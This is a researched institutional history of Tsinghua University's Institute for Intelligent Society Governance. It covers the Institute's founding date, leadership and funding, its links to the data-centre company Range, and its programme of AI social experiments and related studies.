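# Tsinghua University's Institute for Intelligent Society Governance: founding and institutional history

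## What is the Institute, and how did it come to be founded?

The Institute for Intelligent Society Governance (清华大学智能社会治理研究院, or THUISG) is a research institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It studies how the spread of artificial intelligence affects people, organisations and public life, and how governments should respond. Tsinghua created it in 2019 or 2020 as a platform for researchers from across the university. Its dean is Su Jun, a professor in Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management (SPPM). Nearly all public information about the Institute comes from the university, Su or his co-authors, and outsiders have added little on several points, including the founding date.

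Su, a scholar of science and technology policy, holds a doctorate from Xi'an Jiaotong University, according to Tsinghua University's faculty page, and was a visiting scholar at Harvard's Belfer Center, where he worked under the policy scholar Lewis Branscomb. Tsinghua University's *SU Jun* lists a textbook on public policy for science and technology, a catalogue of China's science policy from 1949 to 2010, and work on energy innovation and university research. It also lists a 2004 award for contributing to the strategic research behind China's long-term science plan for 2006 to 2020. It describes him as director of the Center for Science, Technology and Education Policy (CSTEP) and of a university think tank centre then in preparation. Its latest dated item is a prize from 2015, and it does not mention AI or the Institute. Su seems to have come to AI late, after a career studying how governments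 steer technology.

The Institute's English name varies between sources. The Internet Governance Forum's *Launch / Award Event #52 Intelligent Society Development & Governance Research* (2025) names Su as dean of the "Institute for Intelligent Social Governance". This programme entry, for a session at the United Nations' annual meeting on internet policy, lists CSTEP and a Joint Institute that Tsinghua set up with the company Range as separate organisers. Su's institute is also easy to confuse with Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. A China Daily report on an AI governance forum named Xue Lan as dean of the latter and Su as dean of the former.

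### The intelligent society

Su's circle uses the phrase "intelligent society" (智能社会), which appears in the Institute's name, in a particular sense. The fullest account is in *智能社会研究* (Research on the Intelligent Society), a Tsinghua University Press book written in 2025 or later. It defines the intelligent society as a new stage of society in which people use intelligent technologies widely and human and machine intelligence develop together. The book refers to an earlier volume by Su and Huang Cui, a public management scholar at Zhejiang University, as its authors' own.

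In their scheme, digitisation first turned processes into data with sensors and databases. Networks then connected those systems. The intelligent stage begins when algorithms and large models use the data and connections to analyse and decide on their own. They therefore reject the term "smart society", which they trace to IBM's 2008 "Smart Planet" campaign. To them it suggests only cleverness and agility, while 智能 also contains 能, which they read as enabling or empowering.

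They expect large changes. Information becomes abundant and cheap, and recommendation algorithms sort people into closed groups. Platform companies draw workers into flexible jobs, and the traditional work unit loses part of its role in holding society together and setting norms of behaviour. Power shifts from rank in a hierarchy to position in a network, so whoever controls key data or a core algorithm may have more power than a formal superior. Much of this is forecast, and they admit that the intelligent society is too new for anyone to understand thoroughly.

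The book distinguishes two meanings of governing such a society. Officials can use AI as a tool, as in the "city brain" systems that Chinese cities run to manage urban services, or they can govern AI itself, with laws and policies that limit its risks. A health authority does the first when it lets an algorithm dispatch ambulances, and the second when it decides what the supplier may do with patients' data. Using the tool calls for evidence that it improves the service, while governing it calls for evidence of what harm it does, including to people who never chose to use it.

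### What an AI social experiment is

Su proposes getting both kinds of evidence through AI social experiments. Su and Huang set out the method in a paper carried in *智慧教育资讯* (2022), the newsletter of 教育部教育信息化战略研究基地（北京）, a Ministry of Education research base in Beijing. Government and business first introduce an AI system in some area of life. Researchers then measure things they can count or score, such as income, travel habits or public satisfaction, in a group of people or organisations that the system affects and in another that it does not. Finally, they pass what they learn back to developers and officials as technical standards or policy advice.

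Suppose a city has forty neighbourhoods and draws lots to pick twenty that will get an AI system for handling residents' complaints, while the other twenty keep the old telephone line. Researchers survey satisfaction in all forty before the change and again a year later. The average score rises from 60 to 72 in the neighbourhoods with the system and from 60 to 65 in those without it. The 5-point rise without the system reflects whatever else changed in the city that year, so the researchers subtract it from the 12-point rise and estimate the system's effect at 7 points.

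That subtraction works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the system. Choosing the neighbourhoods by lot makes this plausible. If the mayor had picked the twenty richest or most eager neighbourhoods instead, nobody could separate the system's effect from the effects of the neighbourhoods' own characteristics.

In the main description of the method, Su and Huang have researchers choose at random from people already using an AI system, then find others who are not. This gives a representative sample of users, but the method is weak because it does not make users and non-users alike. Later in the paper, they address this by advising researchers to list candidates while the technology is being introduced, so that everyone on the list has as nearly as possible the same chance of exposure. This requires local officials to let researchers in before deciding where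 the technology goes. Su and Huang also accept weaker designs, in which researchers control neither the grouping nor the intervention, because these cost less and carry fewer ethical risks.

Consent is also difficult because people who know they are in an experiment may behave differently. This happened at the Hawthorne factory outside Chicago, where researchers from 1924 onwards looked for ways to make workers more productive. Leaving people uninformed avoids that distortion but takes away their right to refuse. Su and Huang favor informed consent and ethical review, partly because an AI system may go on affecting people long after a study ends.

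Su and Huang's closest model is the Experimental Housing Allowance Program, in which, as they describe it, the US federal government spent 175 million dollars over five years on rent vouchers for tenants in twelve cities. The vouchers tightened the market for low-income rentals but hardly changed rents nearby. Su and Huang want to start sooner. They argue that earlier social experiments began only after problems had spread, and that AI gives researchers a chance to begin before that happens.

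Others have used the label more loosely. In the same newsletter, Tong Lili of Beijing Normal University describes an "experiment" on whether educational apps lighten pupils' workload. It combined three months of user tests at two schools with automated software checks, and scored 100 apps on their logic, performance and interface. It had no comparison group, so it cannot show what pupils would have done without the apps.

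### From the 2017 plan to the first conference

The political opening came in July 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which listed building "a safe and convenient intelligent society" among its main tasks. By this the State Council mostly meant using AI as a tool in public administration, the courts, city management and environmental protection. It also warned that AI could change the structure of employment, upset law and social ethics and invade privacy. In October 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should bring several disciplines together to study AI's legal, ethical and social problems. Su and Huang quote this instruction at the start of their paper.

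*智能社会研究* dates the first move by Su's side to spring 2019, when one of its authors and nine other scholars called on the whole of society to carry out AI social experiments and "explore a Chinese path" for governing the intelligent society. The book calls this the first formal statement of the concept. A footnote in the same chapter concedes that the State Council's plan already contained the phrase, and that the Japanese government had written of a "super-smart society" in January 2016. The book responds that earlier writers mostly meant using intelligent technology as a tool for governing. Its claim to be first therefore holds, at most, for its own definition.

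The book's account of the appeal does not name the organiser or the other nine people, and it omits the day and place of publication. Su was probably the organiser, since the slogan quoted in the book is also the title of an article he published in the journal *中国行政管理* (Chinese Public Administration) in 2021. The closest contemporary support is an article in the newspaper *Guangming Daily* on 26 December 2019, in which Su and Huang wrote that scholars from Tsinghua, Zhejiang University and elsewhere had been the first to propose long-running AI social experiments across many fields. They did not mention spring or a group of ten. It is credible that a proposal went to officials in some form, but the details rest on a book written about six years later by the people who claim the credit.

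In August 2019 the Ministry of Science and Technology issued guidelines for AI pilot zones, where local governments test AI and policies for it, and made social experiments one of the zones' tasks. The guidelines, revised in September 2020, describe these as long-term, interdisciplinary research into AI's effects on individuals, organisations and society. By 31 October 2019 the ministry had approved zones in Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin, Shenzhen, Hangzhou and Hefei, vice-minister Li Meng told a Beijing conference, according to Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019). Nankai University's *Expert Seminar on Tianjin Artificial Intelligence Experimental Area Social Experiment* describes the seminar at which Tianjin later formally opened its experiments, with Nankai researchers playing a leading part.

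The scholars' proposal may well have caused the ministry's decision, but the only people on record connecting the two are the ones who made the proposal. In their December article, Su and Huang put the guidelines directly after their proposal, so a reader will naturally infer that one led to the other.

The first national academic conference on AI social experiments opened at Tsinghua on 12 October 2019, with more than a hundred participants. Tsinghua's think tank centre organised it, and Su, the centre's director, chaired the opening. The *Guangming Daily* report, reprinted in the Ministry of Education newsletter, shows how much backing he had by then. Li Meng called the experiments a long-term social observation and wanted them to be an important part of the pilot zones. Other speakers included a department head from the Ministry of Education, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, and Gu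 Binglin, a former president of Tsinghua. Yao and Gu later co-chaired the Institute's academic advisory committee. Qiu Yong, then Tsinghua's president, promised that the university would pool its resources to study AI's effects on society.

In their December article, Su and Huang explained the urgency. People had only just begun to apply AI, they wrote, so society was not yet locked into particular ways of using it, and research could still influence what engineers built. They were less worried about machines escaping control than some people they cited, such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, and they gave as much space to lost jobs and concentrated wealth as to that risk. They argued that China had to balance market-driven institutions that favour risk with institutions that favour safety, which the humanities and social sciences should inform. By June 2021, Su was head and Huang deputy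 head of the national expert group on social experiments at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. That September, the CAC and other ministries chose a set of experimental bases.

### The launch and the founding date

Tsinghua University announced the Institute in a short English notice, *Tsinghua launches Institute for Intelligent Society Governance*. The Institute was to draw on the university's many disciplines to provide "theoretical support" for research into AI's impact on social governance around the world. At the launch ceremony, Xiang Botao, deputy secretary of the university's Communist Party committee, said Tsinghua was already strong in AI theory, core technology, training and think tank work. He expected the Institute to promote experiments and systematic studies of how an intelligent society works and what problems it brings. He said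 this would help China modernise its system of governance and "take a global lead". Scholars gave talks at a seminar afterwards.

Xiang's reference to experiments ties the Institute to the programme Su had been promoting since 2019. Xiang also gave the Institute two jobs that can conflict: studying how AI affects society, and helping the Chinese state govern better and lead the world in governance. For example, a study showing that a system the government favoured did more harm than good would improve understanding of AI's effects but embarrass the state.

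The notice is undated, and the other sources disagree about the founding year. *智能社会研究* gives 2019. The entry *Institute for Intelligent Society Governance (Tsinghua University)* in ICANNWiki, a wiki on internet governance, gives 2021 with no visible support.

The wiki's date is the easiest to reject, because Tsinghua University's newsletter for 2020 already lists the launch story. The items around it also fit that year, including the university's online celebration of its 109th anniversary and its first online commencement. The list appears to be chronological, and the launch comes after the start of the autumn semester and the welcome ceremony for new undergraduates, so the public launch was probably in autumn 2020. The wiki may have taken its date from the copyright line under the undated notice, which runs from 2001 to 2021.

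Choosing between 2019 and 2020 is harder. Su and his co-authors ought to know when the university approved the Institute, but they also have a reason to prefer 2019, because it puts the founding in the same year as the spring appeal and the first conference. The documents from 2019 provide little support for that date. Su appears in both the October conference report and the December byline as director of the think tank centre, with no mention of the Institute, and Qiu spoke in October of what Tsinghua was going to do.

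Most of this would be consistent if the institute was approved in late 2019 and held its public ceremony in autumn 2020. The pandemic, which had pushed other university events online that spring, could explain the gap. But no approval document or Chinese launch notice has surfaced to confirm this, and the English notice describes the institute as "recently established" without distinguishing the decision from the ceremony. Autumn 2020 is the best-supported date for the public launch, while only the book supports 2019 as the year of formal establishment.

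## Who runs the Institute, where does it sit in Tsinghua, and who pays for it?

Su Jun runs the Institute as dean. Most of his known colleagues come from the School of Public Policy and Management, but the Institute seems to belong to the university as a whole. State grants support at least one staff member's research. Since 2023 Su has also led the Joint Institute, which works on the same subject in partnership with Range, a data-centre company. No budget for either institute has been found.

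### Leadership and staff

Tsinghua appointed its former president Gu Binglin and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao (姚期智) to co-chair the Institute's academic advisory committee, according to *智能社会研究*. Their appointments suggest that the Institute had support well above the level of a single school. It is unclear how much either of them does for the Institute, since neither the committee's other members nor any of its advice is known.

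Wei Yuming is the only researcher besides Su with a confirmed post at the Institute. Tsinghua's CV for Wei lists assistant dean and assistant research professor there from September 2023. Wei took a doctorate at SPPM in 2021, stayed as a postdoctoral fellow, and became an assistant professor in the school in June 2025 while keeping the Institute post. Before joining the Institute, Wei published a 2020 paper with Su and Huang Cui on social experiments as a way of studying AI.

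Zhang Fang, an associate professor at Tsinghua, moderated the Institute's sessions at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in 2022 and 2025. Both times, the forum listed Zhang as deputy or associate director of CSTEP, the policy centre that Su directs. Zhang clearly works with the Institute, but no source lists Zhang as holding a position there.

The evidence is even weaker for the four rapporteurs of the 2022 session: Lian Xiangpeng, Tu Shengming, Zhang Yu and Ren Tianpei. The forum listed them without affiliations, and nothing confirms that any of them works for the Institute. In 2025 the Internet Governance Forum listed Ren, again as rapporteur, under SPPM. Lian is probably the "X. Lian" who wrote a 2025 paper on public trust in intelligent technology with Wei and Su. The four may be Su's students or junior colleagues.

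Huang, who has written with Su about the method of social experiments, is an outside partner. In 2022 she was dean of Zhejiang University's institute for intelligent society governance, which has almost the same name as Tsinghua's.

### A university institute with a policy-school core

Su holds posts in several Tsinghua bodies that work on AI or technology policy. Four of them are especially easy to confuse.

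| Body | Su Jun's post | Other senior figure | On SPPM's list of centres? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Institute | Dean | Wei Yuming, assistant dean | No |
| CSTEP | Director | Zhang Fang, deputy director | Yes |
| The Joint Institute | President | Zhou Chaonan, director | Yes |
| Institute for AI International Governance | Academic member | Xue Lan, dean | No |

*智能社会研究* describes the Institute as a cross-disciplinary platform for organising research on the intelligent society across the university. Guo Yong, vice chair of Tsinghua's University Council, also presented it as a university initiative at the UN forum in June 2025. According to the Internet Governance Forum transcript, he said the Institute had opened a course to all of Tsinghua's graduate students. Guo dated the Institute to 2019, as the book does, although he was speaking at the launch of another book by Su.

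SPPM's website gives this account some indirect support. It lists about two dozen university-affiliated research centres, including CSTEP and the Joint Institute but not the Institute. The Joint Institute is several years younger than the Institute, so the list's age doesn't explain the omission. The omission could be a mistake, since one centre appears twice. But Xue Lan's institute is missing too, and the most likely explanation is that SPPM lists the centres it manages, while these two answer directly to the university.

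SPPM could manage the Institute even if it is a university-level body. Tsinghua University says SPPM manages its Center for Internet Governance, a university-level centre founded in December 2016 that works with four other schools. No source names a managing school or participating departments for the Institute.

At the launch, Tsinghua promised that the Institute would draw on the university's many disciplines, but most of the people whose backgrounds are known come from the policy school. This limits what the Institute can study, because policy scholars can survey the residents of a city that has adopted an AI system but need engineers to find out why the system treats some residents differently. The best evidence of engineers working with Su comes from the Joint Institute, whose team includes people from automation, computer science and electronics.

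CSTEP and the Institute work closely together and are hard for outsiders to tell apart, and no document sets out how they divide the work. They jointly hosted the 2022 forum session, organised by a bureau of the CAC, the internet regulator. Su spoke as dean of the Institute, and Zhang moderated for CSTEP. It is plausible that CSTEP is the working research group and the Institute is the name Su's team uses with ministries and the rest of the university.

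The Institute for AI International Governance is a separate organisation with some of the same people. Its head, Xue Lan, is dean of Tsinghua's Schwarzman College. According to his biography there, he also directs the China Institute for Science and Technology Policy, where Tsinghua University lists Su as deputy director. Yao chairs the academic committee of Xue's institute, according to Tsinghua University's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024), a notice about an article in *Science* on extreme risks from AI that Yao and Xue wrote with others. Xue's institute, judging by its name, is mainly concerned with how countries govern AI together, while Su's is more concerned with how AI affects life and work inside China.

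### The Joint Institute and Range

The Joint Institute's full name includes the name of its partner, Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei Range (Langfang) Digital Information. Zhou Chaonan, who represented Range at the 2025 forum, said that she and Su had set up the Joint Institute in 2023 because her interest in the social effects of AI matched his academic vision.

The partner company is the controlling shareholder of Range Technology (润泽科技), which trades on the Shenzhen stock exchange, according to 润泽科技's *2024 年年度报告* (2025). Zhou chairs Range and is one of the three people who ultimately control it. Range builds and runs data centres that house servers for internet and cloud companies, mostly through telecoms operators. It also sells computing power for training and running AI models. Its revenue was 4.36 billion yuan in 2024 and 5.67 billion in 2025. Its operating capacity is about 750 megawatts and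 its planned capacity about 6 gigawatts, according to 润泽科技's *2025年度环境、社会和公司治理（ESG）报告* (2026).

Range therefore stands to gain as AI spreads. According to Tsinghua University's *Joint Institute for Intelligent Society* (2024), the Joint Institute's researchers are to develop value systems and technical standards for assessing how intelligent technologies affect society. They are also to "accelerate the development and responsible deployment of general artificial intelligence" in China. These aims can conflict, because strict standards could slow deployment, which would reduce demand for Range's computing power.

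Zhou is also more than a sponsor, since she and Su co-wrote the book of case studies they presented in 2025. The research report listed in that year's forum programme covers the relationship between digital technology and environmental sustainability. Range has a direct interest in this subject, since its green electricity purchases alone came to about 2.4 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025. There is no evidence that the company has altered any finding, but work on its own industry that its chair helped to write is not independent.

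Tsinghua has set up similar partnerships with other companies. In August 2021 it founded a joint institute for data governance engineering with China Electronics Corporation, a state-owned technology group. Meng Qingguo, an SPPM professor, directs it from an office in the school. According to Tsinghua University (2024), the institute combines research resources from several departments with the company's industrial strengths. Its researchers study the theory and law of data governance, advise on policy, develop courses and organise conferences, and are expected to turn their findings into practical applications. Tsinghua University (2024) does not specify what the company pays or what rights it has over the research.

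Another of these partnerships, a database institute with the company Client Service International, held its first management committee meeting on the day it opened, according to Tsinghua University. A similar committee might explain why the Joint Institute appears to have two heads. Tsinghua calls Su its president, while the forum's programme calls Zhou its director. Zhou could have chaired a management committee while Su ran the research, but no published document confirms that the Joint Institute has one.

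The Joint Institute has not replaced the Institute. Wei took up a post at the Institute in the year the Joint Institute opened and still holds it, and the forum listed both bodies as organisers in 2025. It is less clear whether they have separate staff. Tsinghua counts more than 30 scholars, postdoctoral fellows and doctoral candidates at the Joint Institute but names only Su, and it gives no comparable figure for the Institute.

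The research that the two present suggests they overlap considerably. Zhou described the reports as results of Range's partnership with Tsinghua, which began in 2023. But the forum's programme describes the 2025 edition as a summary of five years of research and practice, which would have begun around 2020. So the Joint Institute has probably taken up work that Su's team began under the Institute. It is best understood as a sister body with the same academic leader and, quite possibly, many of the same researchers.

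### Evidence on funding

The firmest evidence of state funding is Wei's CV, which lists eight projects under public programmes. Wei leads four of them. Two of those four have grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, a state research funder, and are about how policy shapes public opinion and whether people accept digital government. The other two come from a think tank programme of the China Association for Science and Technology. One is about AI's social impact, studied through autonomous driving, and the other is about how social experiments could help govern the ethics of new technologies.

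In the remaining four, Wei is a task leader, responsible for one part of a larger project. Three belong to the national science and technology major project on new-generation AI. One uses social experiments to assess AI's overall impact, another deals with the ethics and standards of such experiments, and the third evaluates AI governance and security. The fourth, under the National Key R&D Program, concerns technology for monitoring and governing internet addiction among minors.

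The state is therefore paying for research on the method that Su has promoted since 2019. But the CV does not give the grants' amounts, their dates or the part of Tsinghua that holds them. Wei joined the Institute only in September 2023, so some projects may have started earlier. The grants show how one staff member finances research, but they are not enough to work out the Institute's budget.

Government commissions are harder to document. Guo said the CAC and other ministries had given "robust support" to the country's experimental bases. He did not say whether this included money or whether the Institute received any of it. The university probably pays some of the Institute's running costs, such as salaries and premises, but no figures are available.

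Range is the obvious source of money for the Joint Institute, but the amount is not known. At the 2025 forum, Zhou announced plans for a Range fund at Tsinghua to reward teachers and students who contribute to intelligent society governance. She gave no sum or starting date, and there is no known later notice confirming that the fund exists. According to the forum's session report, Range will "continue to support" research, training and industrial applications in the field, which implies that it was already contributing in some form.

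Range's stock market filings may not help much here, because the company named in the partnership is the parent, while the annual and ESG reports cover the listed company and its subsidiaries. If the parent pays Tsinghua directly, the payment would not normally appear in the listed company's accounts.

It is also unknown whether any of Range's money reaches the Institute. The two institutes share a leader and organise events together, so the company could support the Institute's work without giving it a grant, for example by paying a researcher who works for both. To rule this out, Tsinghua would have to publish the partnership agreement or separate accounts for the two institutes.

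## What has the Institute done since it was founded?

Most of the Institute's known work concerns China's national programme of AI social experiments. Tsinghua says the Institute has done research, trained students, guided practice and worked on standards in this field. Su Jun's team also presented the programme at the UN's Internet Governance Forum every year from 2022 to 2025, and has written books about it. But two of the most ambitious studies Su has co-authored carry SPPM's name, not the Institute's.

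Little is on record about the Institute's first two years, but its founding date is now clearer. Tsinghua University's notice for a student competition, *清华大学2026年中国智能社会治理公共政策案例分析大赛报名通知* (2026), gives the date as November 2019. This supports the view that Tsinghua approved the Institute in late 2019 and launched it publicly the following autumn. The notice also credits the Institute with the 2019 appeal for AI social experiments, but if *智能社会研究* is right that Su's side made the appeal in spring, the Institute did not yet exist at the time.

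### The national programme of experiments

In September 2021 the CAC and other ministries chose 92 experimental bases. Ten are comprehensive bases that test AI across many areas of public life, and 82 are specialised bases that each focus on a single field, such as education. That December the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Communist Party body above the CAC, issued an informatisation plan for 2021 to 2025 that set out what the experiments should study. The *Smart Education Newsletter* (2022) of the Ministry of Education's Educational Informatization Strategy Research Base reprints the relevant passage.

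The plan covers six fields. In medicine, researchers are to study how AI diagnosis and medical robots affect patients and staff. In city management, they are to study traffic, administrative efficiency and residents' satisfaction. In elderly care, they are to examine whether AI is associated with greater happiness among old people and how it changes the work of carers. Environmental experiments are to cover monitoring and its effects on privacy, and education experiments are to cover how AI changes teaching and pupils. The sixth field is risk prevention, which would combine AI with satellite images and video surveillance to give early warning of accidents and natural disasters. The commission also wanted a research platform for very large-scale simulations of society.

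In some of these fields the commission left the result open, so researchers could find, for example, that AI makes old people no happier. But in risk prevention the task is to reduce loss of life and property, which leaves researchers less room to conclude that a surveillance system does not work or intrudes too much on privacy.

Su has given most of the public figures on the programme's size. He said the bases were in 22 provinces, according to the transcript of the Internet Governance Forum's *Open Forum #30 Intelligent Society Governance Based on Experimentalism* (2023). A year later he said the programme had more than 2,000 "scenarios", or settings in which people use an AI system, and involved about 30,000 people. He said at the Internet Governance Forum's *Launch of 2024 White Paper on Intelligent Society Governance* (2024) that he knew of no other social experiment on AI as large.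 He repeated the figures for scenarios and people in June 2025.

The figures average about 22 scenarios per base and 15 people per scenario. If the 30,000 are the people researchers are studying, a typical scenario is too small to detect any but a very large effect. If they are the officials and researchers who run the tests, nobody has said how many people the tests affect. Su did not say which he meant or how many scenarios have a comparison group. In 2025 he called the programme an AI "application program", and many of the scenarios may just be places where a local government has started using AI.

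Accounts of who started the programme also differ. According to the Internet Governance Forum's written report on the 2024 event, Su said that Tsinghua "initiated the Chinese government's AI social experiment project in 2021". In the transcript, he says the government launched it. The transcript's version is more plausible, because ministries chose the bases and a party commission wrote the plan. Tsinghua's scholars had proposed experiments of this kind two years earlier, and Su headed the CAC's expert group by the time the bases were chosen. He was therefore well placed to advise on the choice, but no document shows what he or the Institute recommended.

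The Institute's best-documented contribution is to standards. Su said in 2023 that "the university", evidently Tsinghua, was the main organisation in the secretariat of a national working group on standards for the social use of intelligent technologies. Long Kai, a CAC official, said in 2024 that the group also covered evaluation. A secretariat normally organises the drafting, so this role could give Tsinghua considerable influence over how Chinese officials judge AI systems.

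In June 2025 Guo Yong, the vice chair of Tsinghua's University Council, reported on a larger set of guidelines, the 2025 edition, for developing and governing the intelligent society. The CAC and the State Administration for Market Regulation were organising the work, with research from Tsinghua, the China National Institute of Standardization and others. Guo said government departments already had the text and it would be published soon, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Launch / Award Event #52 Intelligent Society Development & Governance Research* (2025). It is unclear whether the guidelines have been published since.

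These are roles of the university, and the Institute's share in them is harder to determine. Peng Gang, a vice president of Tsinghua, said in 2024 that the Institute had worked on standardisation and "practical guidance", but gave no examples. There is no record of the Institute training staff at the bases. In education, the ministry held its own training, and Beijing Normal University, Peking University and East China Normal University ran related research. For evaluation, the 2024 book by Su's team proposes indicators for AI's social effects, but no scores for the 92 bases are public.

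Tsinghua also has its own base. The principals of its attached high school and primary school have both appeared at the UN forum as co-heads of the base, and the primary school's principal spoke in 2025 about smart education and a low-carbon campus. The university is therefore helping to write standards for a programme it also takes part in. This could give the drafters useful experience, but it is also a reason for outsiders to assess the results.

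### Four years at the UN's internet forum

The Institute first appeared at the Internet Governance Forum in 2022, in an hour-long online session that a CAC bureau organised and the Institute hosted with CSTEP. Four of the seven speakers came from Chinese universities or public bodies outside Tsinghua, including the CAC. The foreign speakers were the American computer scientist John Hopcroft, who won the Turing Award in 1986, and Simon Marvin, a scholar of cities at the University of Sheffield. Su argued for AI social experiments. Hopcroft called for everyone with a stake in AI governance to have a voice, and for more attention to people whom AI systems marginalise.

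According to the Internet Governance Forum, the speakers ended by proposing a global academic alliance, an international cooperation fund, a platform for sharing data from AI social experiments, and more training. The alliance, fund and platform do not appear in the forum's reports on the Institute's sessions over the next three years, so they probably never got beyond the proposal stage. Range's planned fund is a different one, for teachers and students at Tsinghua.

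At the forum's October 2023 meeting in Japan, Su asked for less than he had before. According to the Internet Governance Forum, he called for academic conferences and journals, while the panel as a whole wanted international standards. A Chinese journal, *智能社会研究*, which has the same title as the later book, had already started in 2022, and its first issue included an article by Su. Su spent much of his talk on ChatGPT, which had been released since the previous session. He argued that such systems produce knowledge without human authors, weaken trust between people and may eventually become authorities that shape what people believe.

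The CAC organised the 2023 session too, but the Tsinghua bodies took over in 2024, when a CAC official gave a speech. That year's forum was in Riyadh, where the Institute, CSTEP and the Joint Institute held a seminar on 15 December, listed as the Internet Governance Forum's *Day 0 Event #172 Major challenges and gaps in intelligent society governance* (2024). They launched a book three days later. The Institute had also planned a booth on a citizen-service platform, smart farming in Ordos and an intelligent mining system, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Village Booth #69 Institute for Intelligent Society Governance, Tsinghua University* (2024). Another listing, the Internet Governance Forum's *Open Forum #16 Governance Gaps in Intelligent Society* (2024), has the same theme as the seminar but mostly different speakers and no report. The seminar may have replaced that session.

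One talk at the seminar shows why controlled experiments would be useful. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #172 Major challenges and gaps in intelligent society governance* (2024), Gong Ke, a former president of Nankai University, cited as a sign of progress that Hangzhou, with the help of AI, had gone from about the fourth most congested city in China to the 57th in five years. He gave no comparison that would isolate the effect of AI. New roads or metro lines could also have reduced the traffic, and a city's rank improves when congestion gets worse in other cities.

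In June 2025 the Tsinghua team launched another book at the forum and held a short talk on AI and sustainable development. In the talk, Guo listed the Institute's main research areas: information cocoons, social polarisation, changes in employment and the energy transition. A CAC official and a "youth ambassador" of the Institute also spoke, according to Digital Watch's *Lightning Talk #246 AI for Sustainable Development Public Private Sector Roles* (2025).

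Su and his colleagues treat these appearances as a sign of international approval. In *智能社会研究* they write that the United Nations set up events on the intelligent society four years running and invited their team to organise them. The listings suggest that the team applied for its places, as the one for the 2024 open forum explains why the organisers "prefer hosting a panel". The forum as a whole held more than 300 sessions that year and drew over 10,000 participants, of whom a little over 30 came to the book launch. The sessions gave Su's team a chance to meet foreign scholars, but they are weak evidence that the UN or foreign governments have endorsed its approach.

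### Studies and books

The most prominent study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, deals with information cocoons, in which people see an ever narrower range of content. Li Yong's group in Tsinghua's electronic engineering department led the work, and Su and Zhang Fang were co-authors. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua team reaches milestone in complex socio-technical system*, the researchers analysed the behaviour of 570 million users of news and video services. After a year, more than 57 per cent of active users had lower information entropy than before.

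Information entropy measures how varied the content a person watches is. It is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all topics, where *p* is the share of her viewing time spent on each topic. Someone who divides her time equally among four topics has an entropy of 2 bits. If she later spends 70 per cent of it on one topic and 10 per cent on each of the others, her entropy falls to about 1.36 bits.

The university overstates the finding when it presents the 57 per cent as proof that cocoons are a serious problem. If people's tastes drifted at random, about half would show some fall over a year. With so many users, the excess over half is unlikely to be chance, but its importance depends largely on the size of the typical fall, which the announcement does not give. Some users may also have narrowed their interests by themselves, and the announcement does not describe a comparison group who used the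 same services without recommendations.

To explain how cocoons form, the researchers built a mathematical model of the loop between users and algorithms. An algorithm offers content similar to what a user liked before, the user responds, and the response shapes the next offer. The simulated system ends up diverse, partly cocooned or deeply cocooned, depending on how strongly the algorithm relies on similarity and how it uses positive and negative reactions. The model predicts critical transitions between these states, so if it is right, a modest change to an algorithm could sometimes greatly change what people see.

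Su, Zhang and Li's group also worked together on a simulated society. *AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, July 2026) describes a system in which language models play more than 10,000 people. These agents had 5 million interactions with each other and their surroundings, or up to about 500 each. The researchers used them to study polarisation, inflammatory messages, universal basic income, hurricanes and urban sustainability. They could survey or interview the agents and change their circumstances.

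Simulation avoids a central difficulty of AI social experiments. A city can't both adopt a policy and go without it, but researchers can run a simulated city twice, once with a basic income and once without. The value of the results depends on whether the simulated agents behave like people. Piao and colleagues report that their results agree with real experiments. That is encouraging, but the language models' training data may have included accounts of those experiments, so predicting the effects of an untried policy would be a better test. AgentSociety resembles the simulation platform in the 2021 plan, but nothing on record links the two.

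Both papers list Su and Zhang under SPPM, and neither mentions the Institute. Guo still counted research on information cocoons among its contributions, which is understandable because the Institute's dean co-wrote the study. But based on the papers, the credit belongs to electronic engineering and SPPM.

The books are closer to the Institute's own agenda. Su and Huang Cui published *社会实验理论与方法评介*, a review of the theory and methods of social experiments, in 2023. At the end of 2022, Su and Zhou Chaonan of Range decided to write *Research on Intelligent Society Development and Governance (2024)* together. Its 28 chapters cover AI technology and its social effects, Chinese case studies, standards and the approaches of four countries. According to the forum's report, the team launched the English version in Riyadh. But Su told the audience that he had brought an English executive summary and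 that Tsinghua University Press would soon publish the book, which runs to about half a million Chinese characters.

For the 2025 book *The Chinese Story of Intelligent Society Development and Governance*, Su and Zhou chose ten cases, partly from fieldwork in Ordos, a city in Inner Mongolia. Su again presented a summary, and said that Springer would publish the book in 2026. According to the Internet Governance Forum, the cases show AI energising local communities and making citizens happier. Su and Zhou picked the cases to tell a positive story, so the book can show that AI sometimes helps, but not how often.

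*智能社会研究* marks a change in Su's argument. He and his co-authors still recommend social experiments, but they also propose "experimentalist governance". They expect traditional bureaucracy and top-down commands to fail in an intelligent society, and they expect ordinary people to have to work out where to draw the line between human and machine through countless small attempts, reviewing what happened and adjusting each time. *智能社会研究* calls this the only feasible way to deal with such uncertainty.

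This is much looser than a controlled experiment. A village that tries an AI system and changes the part it dislikes has learned something useful with little effort, but it has no comparison group. Trial and adjustment also works badly for harms that appear slowly or fall on people with little say in the village.

### Who answers for harm

The experiments raise another difficulty, which Yu and Li (2024), in *Intelligence Social Experiments*, call a "responsibility gap". Yu Ding works at Zhejiang University and Li Zhengfeng at Tsinghua's centre for science, technology and society. They distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. They argue that the gap arises in particular settings where people test AI, and that closing it is urgent because the solutions would also help people write ethical rules for AI in general.

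Suppose a base for elderly care tests a fall-detection system that misses a fall, and a resident dies. As the terms are usually used, there is a culpability gap if everyone followed the rules and nobody deserves blame. There is a gap in moral accountability if nobody can explain to the family why the system failed, and in public accountability if officials cannot justify the trial to citizens. A gap in active responsibility starts earlier, when the supplier, the care home and the researchers each assume that preventing such failures is someone else's job.

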